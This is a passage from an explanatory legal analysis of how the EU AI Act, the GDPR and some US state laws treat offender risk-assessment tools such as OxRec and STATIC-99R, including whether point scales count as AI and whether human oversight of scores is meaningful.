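| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for all systems that public authorities use, including older ones |

The original Act set the 2030 deadline, and the Omnibus kept it. OxRec went into service in 2018, so most of the duties may not apply to it until twelve years later.

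The gap between the last two dates gives prison services an odd incentive to introduce tools early and avoid redesigning them. A service that introduces a tool in November 2027 can use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply, while one that waits until January 2028 has to comply at once. For a tool already in use, a significant redesign after December 2027 brings the duties forward. Correcting OxRec's swapped formulas probably wouldn't count as such a redesign, because it restores the published version. Retraining the tool on Dutch data might, even though the Inspectorate recommends regular retraining.

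A duty that already applied became weaker in July 2026. Organisations previously had to do what they could to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Now they only have to support the development of that understanding, and under the new text they needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A probation service could therefore comply by running a course, even if its officers still couldn't tell when a score was likely to be unreliable.

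The Future of Privacy Forum reported no announced enforcement action under the ban a year after it took effect. Until August 2030, an older tool like OxRec can be lawful under the Act because an officer makes the final assessment, and the Act does not require the service to show that officers make it well.

### Is a point scale artificial intelligence?

The Act covers only "AI systems", which under its definition "may" adapt after release but don't have to. OxRec doesn't keep learning while in use, but that doesn't stop it from being an AI system, contrary to what the Dutch probation service told the Inspectorate. As Bijlsma and colleagues explain, most machine-learning systems now in use don't keep learning either.

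It is harder to tell whether OxRec is capable of inference, which the definition does require. A system must infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions. A recital adds that this must go beyond basic data processing, since even a pocket calculator turns inputs into outputs.

The Inspectorate found that the way the developers built OxRec involved inference. They used Cox regression, a statistical method devised in the 1970s to estimate patients' chances of survival. They applied it to the Swedish prisoners' records, labelled with whether and when each prisoner had reoffended, to calculate how much weight each fact should have. The Inspectorate calls this supervised machine learning.

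The Inspectorate took the opposite view of three other tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. It said that people had devised the scoring rules of all three, so the tools made no inferences and the Act didn't apply. One of them, STATIC-99R, has ten questions about matters such as age, earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger, and most answers add 0 or 1 point.

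Bijlsma and colleagues think the Inspectorate sounds too sure on both counts. In classical statistics, a researcher decides which facts to include and how they combine, and the computer only sets the weights. A neural network might also identify, for example, young defendants with many convictions as a separate risk group without anyone specifying that group. The EU's Court of Justice could decide that inference requires something like this, which would put OxRec outside the Act. But naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only sets weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists call it machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, but they aren't binding.

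The argument about STATIC-99R is weaker still. The exception for human rules seems to be meant for simple operations, such as searching a database for everyone who bought a product last month. According to the Inspectorate's own appendix, STATIC-99R's developers looked for the facts most closely associated with sexual reoffending, so its points came partly from data. The American PSA, whose rounded weights seem to come from a regression, would be just as hard to classify. A clerk could also add up its points on paper, and Bijlsma and colleagues note that a tool completed on paper doesn't meet the definition's requirement of being "machine-based".

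The Inspectorate's figures show what depends on this distinction.

| | OxRec | STATIC-99R | STABLE-2007 | ACUTE-2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, according to the Inspectorate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tested on Dutch offenders | Yes, before its introduction in 2018 (study published in 2019) | Yes, in 2014, with data from 1995–2002 | No known test | No known test |
| Uses per year, 2023–2024 | 43,500 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 400 |
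| Officers' judgement matched the result | 78% | 82.1% for the three combined | | |

If the Inspectorate is right, the Act will eventually require evidence of accuracy for OxRec but not for two tools that nobody is known to have tested in the Netherlands. Officers agree with those two tools at least as often as with OxRec. The two tools are less worrying in some ways, because the officers who use them take a course of about six months and can see how many points each answer adds, and the Inspectorate found no faults in the software. But none of this shows whether a "high" rating on STABLE-2007 is accurate for Dutch offenders.

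Bijlsma and colleagues warn that a broad definition of AI could turn the Act into a law on statistics, covering ordinary formulas in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow one would exclude formulas that affect people's liberty, even though the Act specifically lists such uses as high-risk. They leave the choice to the Court of Justice. The broad reading is better for preventing blind trust, because an official who has never seen a validation study has equally little basis for trusting a formula whether a computer or a committee chose its weights. A narrow reading would also let an agency avoid the Act's duties by replacing a regression formula with a hand-made scale that predicts slightly worse.

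### When the score counts as the decision

An organisation could get around a law against decisions made "solely" by machines by adding a person who approves whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case about credit.

SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined the method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts important decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to information about the logic behind them. SCHUFA said that the bank had made the decision.

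The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't have gotten an explanation of the score, because the duty to explain its logic would have fallen on the bank, which didn't know it, and not on SCHUFA, which did. Eric Loomis faced much the same problem when he tried to challenge his COMPAS score.

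The ruling doesn't directly govern most police forces and prisons, because a separate directive from 2016 applies when they process data to prevent or punish crime. Article 11 of that directive restricts solely automated decisions in similar words, so the court's reasoning should apply there too. However, national law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. The ruling may affect the Dutch probation service more directly, since the Inspectorate applied the GDPR rather than the directive to the service's tools.

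Someone would still have to show that officials draw strongly on the score. That would be easy for Louisiana's TIGER if European law applied there, because the parole board can't hear most prisoners whom TIGER rates above low risk. It would be much harder for OxRec, because officers might often have reached the same view without it, and a judge then makes a further decision. The judge in Dane County, who changed few decisions after seeing the PSA, clearly wasn't drawing strongly on it.

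SCHUFA's reasoning improves on a rule that a token signature can satisfy, because the result depends on what people do with a score. But a defendant would need evidence about hundreds of other cases to prove strong reliance, and usually only the agency has that evidence. The test also measures dependence regardless of the tool's quality, so a bank that nearly always follows an excellent score is treated the same as one that nearly always follows a random score.

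### What American states require

In 2025, Virginia passed a law on the use of AI tools in criminal justice decisions, from pretrial release and prosecution to sentencing and parole. The judge or other responsible official has to make the decision, even when a tool has supplied a recommendation or prediction. People can challenge the use of that output in any way the law already permits.

Almost every judge in the studies described earlier would have complied with a law that requires a human decision, including those who overrode scores badly and those who ignored them. The right to object may not add much either, because a lawyer who can't see the formula or a local validation study has little to base an objection on.

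Two state laws from 2019 are more useful for keeping reliance in check. Idaho requires the records used to build and validate a pretrial tool to be open to the public, and doesn't let a company use trade secrecy to withhold them from a defendant. California requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. If a California county's scores became random, a validation study should reveal it within about three years. Publishing a bad result wouldn't by itself remove the tool, but it would give judges and defence lawyers a reason to stop trusting it.

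The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, set up a task force on AI in June 2025, which has since produced non-binding guidance called *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice: A User Decision Framework*. According to RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), written for the same task force, the framework gives officials a process for evaluating, deploying and overseeing AI tools. RAND warns that people often govern very different tools, from software that writes police reports to software that predicts violence, as if they were one technology. An officer can check a draft report against what she saw, but she can't check a prediction until months later, so a rule that works for reports may do little for predictions.

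### Can people do the oversight the law asks of them?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen described earlier, thinks such laws rest on a mistake. He surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbade decisions made solely by machine, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the algorithm, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

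His first objection is that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. People struggle to tell good predictions from bad ones, and explanations and training don't reliably help. If he is right, even a sincere and well-informed overseer provides little protection.

Green also argues that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed tools. A government can answer complaints about an inaccurate or unfair algorithm by saying that a person always decides. The vendor can blame the official for misusing the tool, and nobody has to justify using it in the first place. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, made a similar complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

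OxRec's legal position illustrates what Green fears. The officer's involvement exempts the tool from the ban, but nobody has checked whether officers catch its mistakes. His criticism applies less to the AI Act as a whole because the Act also imposes duties on accuracy and data, though this defence will be stronger once those duties apply.

Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision in question. If it planned to rely on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, it would need evidence that they could. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval.

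For a county considering the PSA, this would mean testing the scores on local defendants and finding out whether judges decide better with them than without. A training session on automation bias wouldn't be enough. If the evidence showed that judges' overrides made decisions worse, the county couldn't rely on the power to override to justify using the scores. It would have to find another safeguard or abandon the plan.

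The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping, because child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County protected some families from miscalculated scores. Human decisions also have purposes besides catching statistical errors. A defendant can tell a judge that a pending charge belongs to someone else, and a higher court can ask the judge for reasons. Green could accept both points, because he objects to treating a person's presence as proof that a tool is safe.

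A more serious difficulty is the number of cases needed to prove that a tool helps. The interim results from Dane County covered 1,891 cases, which was too few to rule out a modest improvement or deterioration. A small county might never collect enough cases to show a modest benefit. Refusing the tool would leave decisions to unaided judges, who have never had to pass such a test and who, in New York, seem to have made many avoidable mistakes. Counties could share some of the work by running trials together, but they would still need local data on how often people at each score fail.

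Requiring proof before a tool is used also has limits. The Dutch study of OxRec came before the tool was introduced, but it didn't test the service's faulty software. An approval process that ended once the tool was adopted might have accepted the study and missed every later problem.

Even good rules about evidence need someone to enforce them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has published standards for risk profiling that apply whether or not a tool counts as AI. They allow an agency to use a factor that is likely to stand in for race or nationality only under strict conditions, including evidence that the factor substantially improves the tool and continuous monitoring of its quality. The Inspectorate found that the probation service hadn't met these conditions for neighbourhood or income. The GDPR also required the service to assess the privacy risks of profiling tools in advance,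 but it had no such assessment for any of the four tools, and its assessment of the advisory process as a whole didn't mention algorithms. After a law professor's warning and questions in parliament in 2020, the service still took no steps to prevent or measure possible discrimination.
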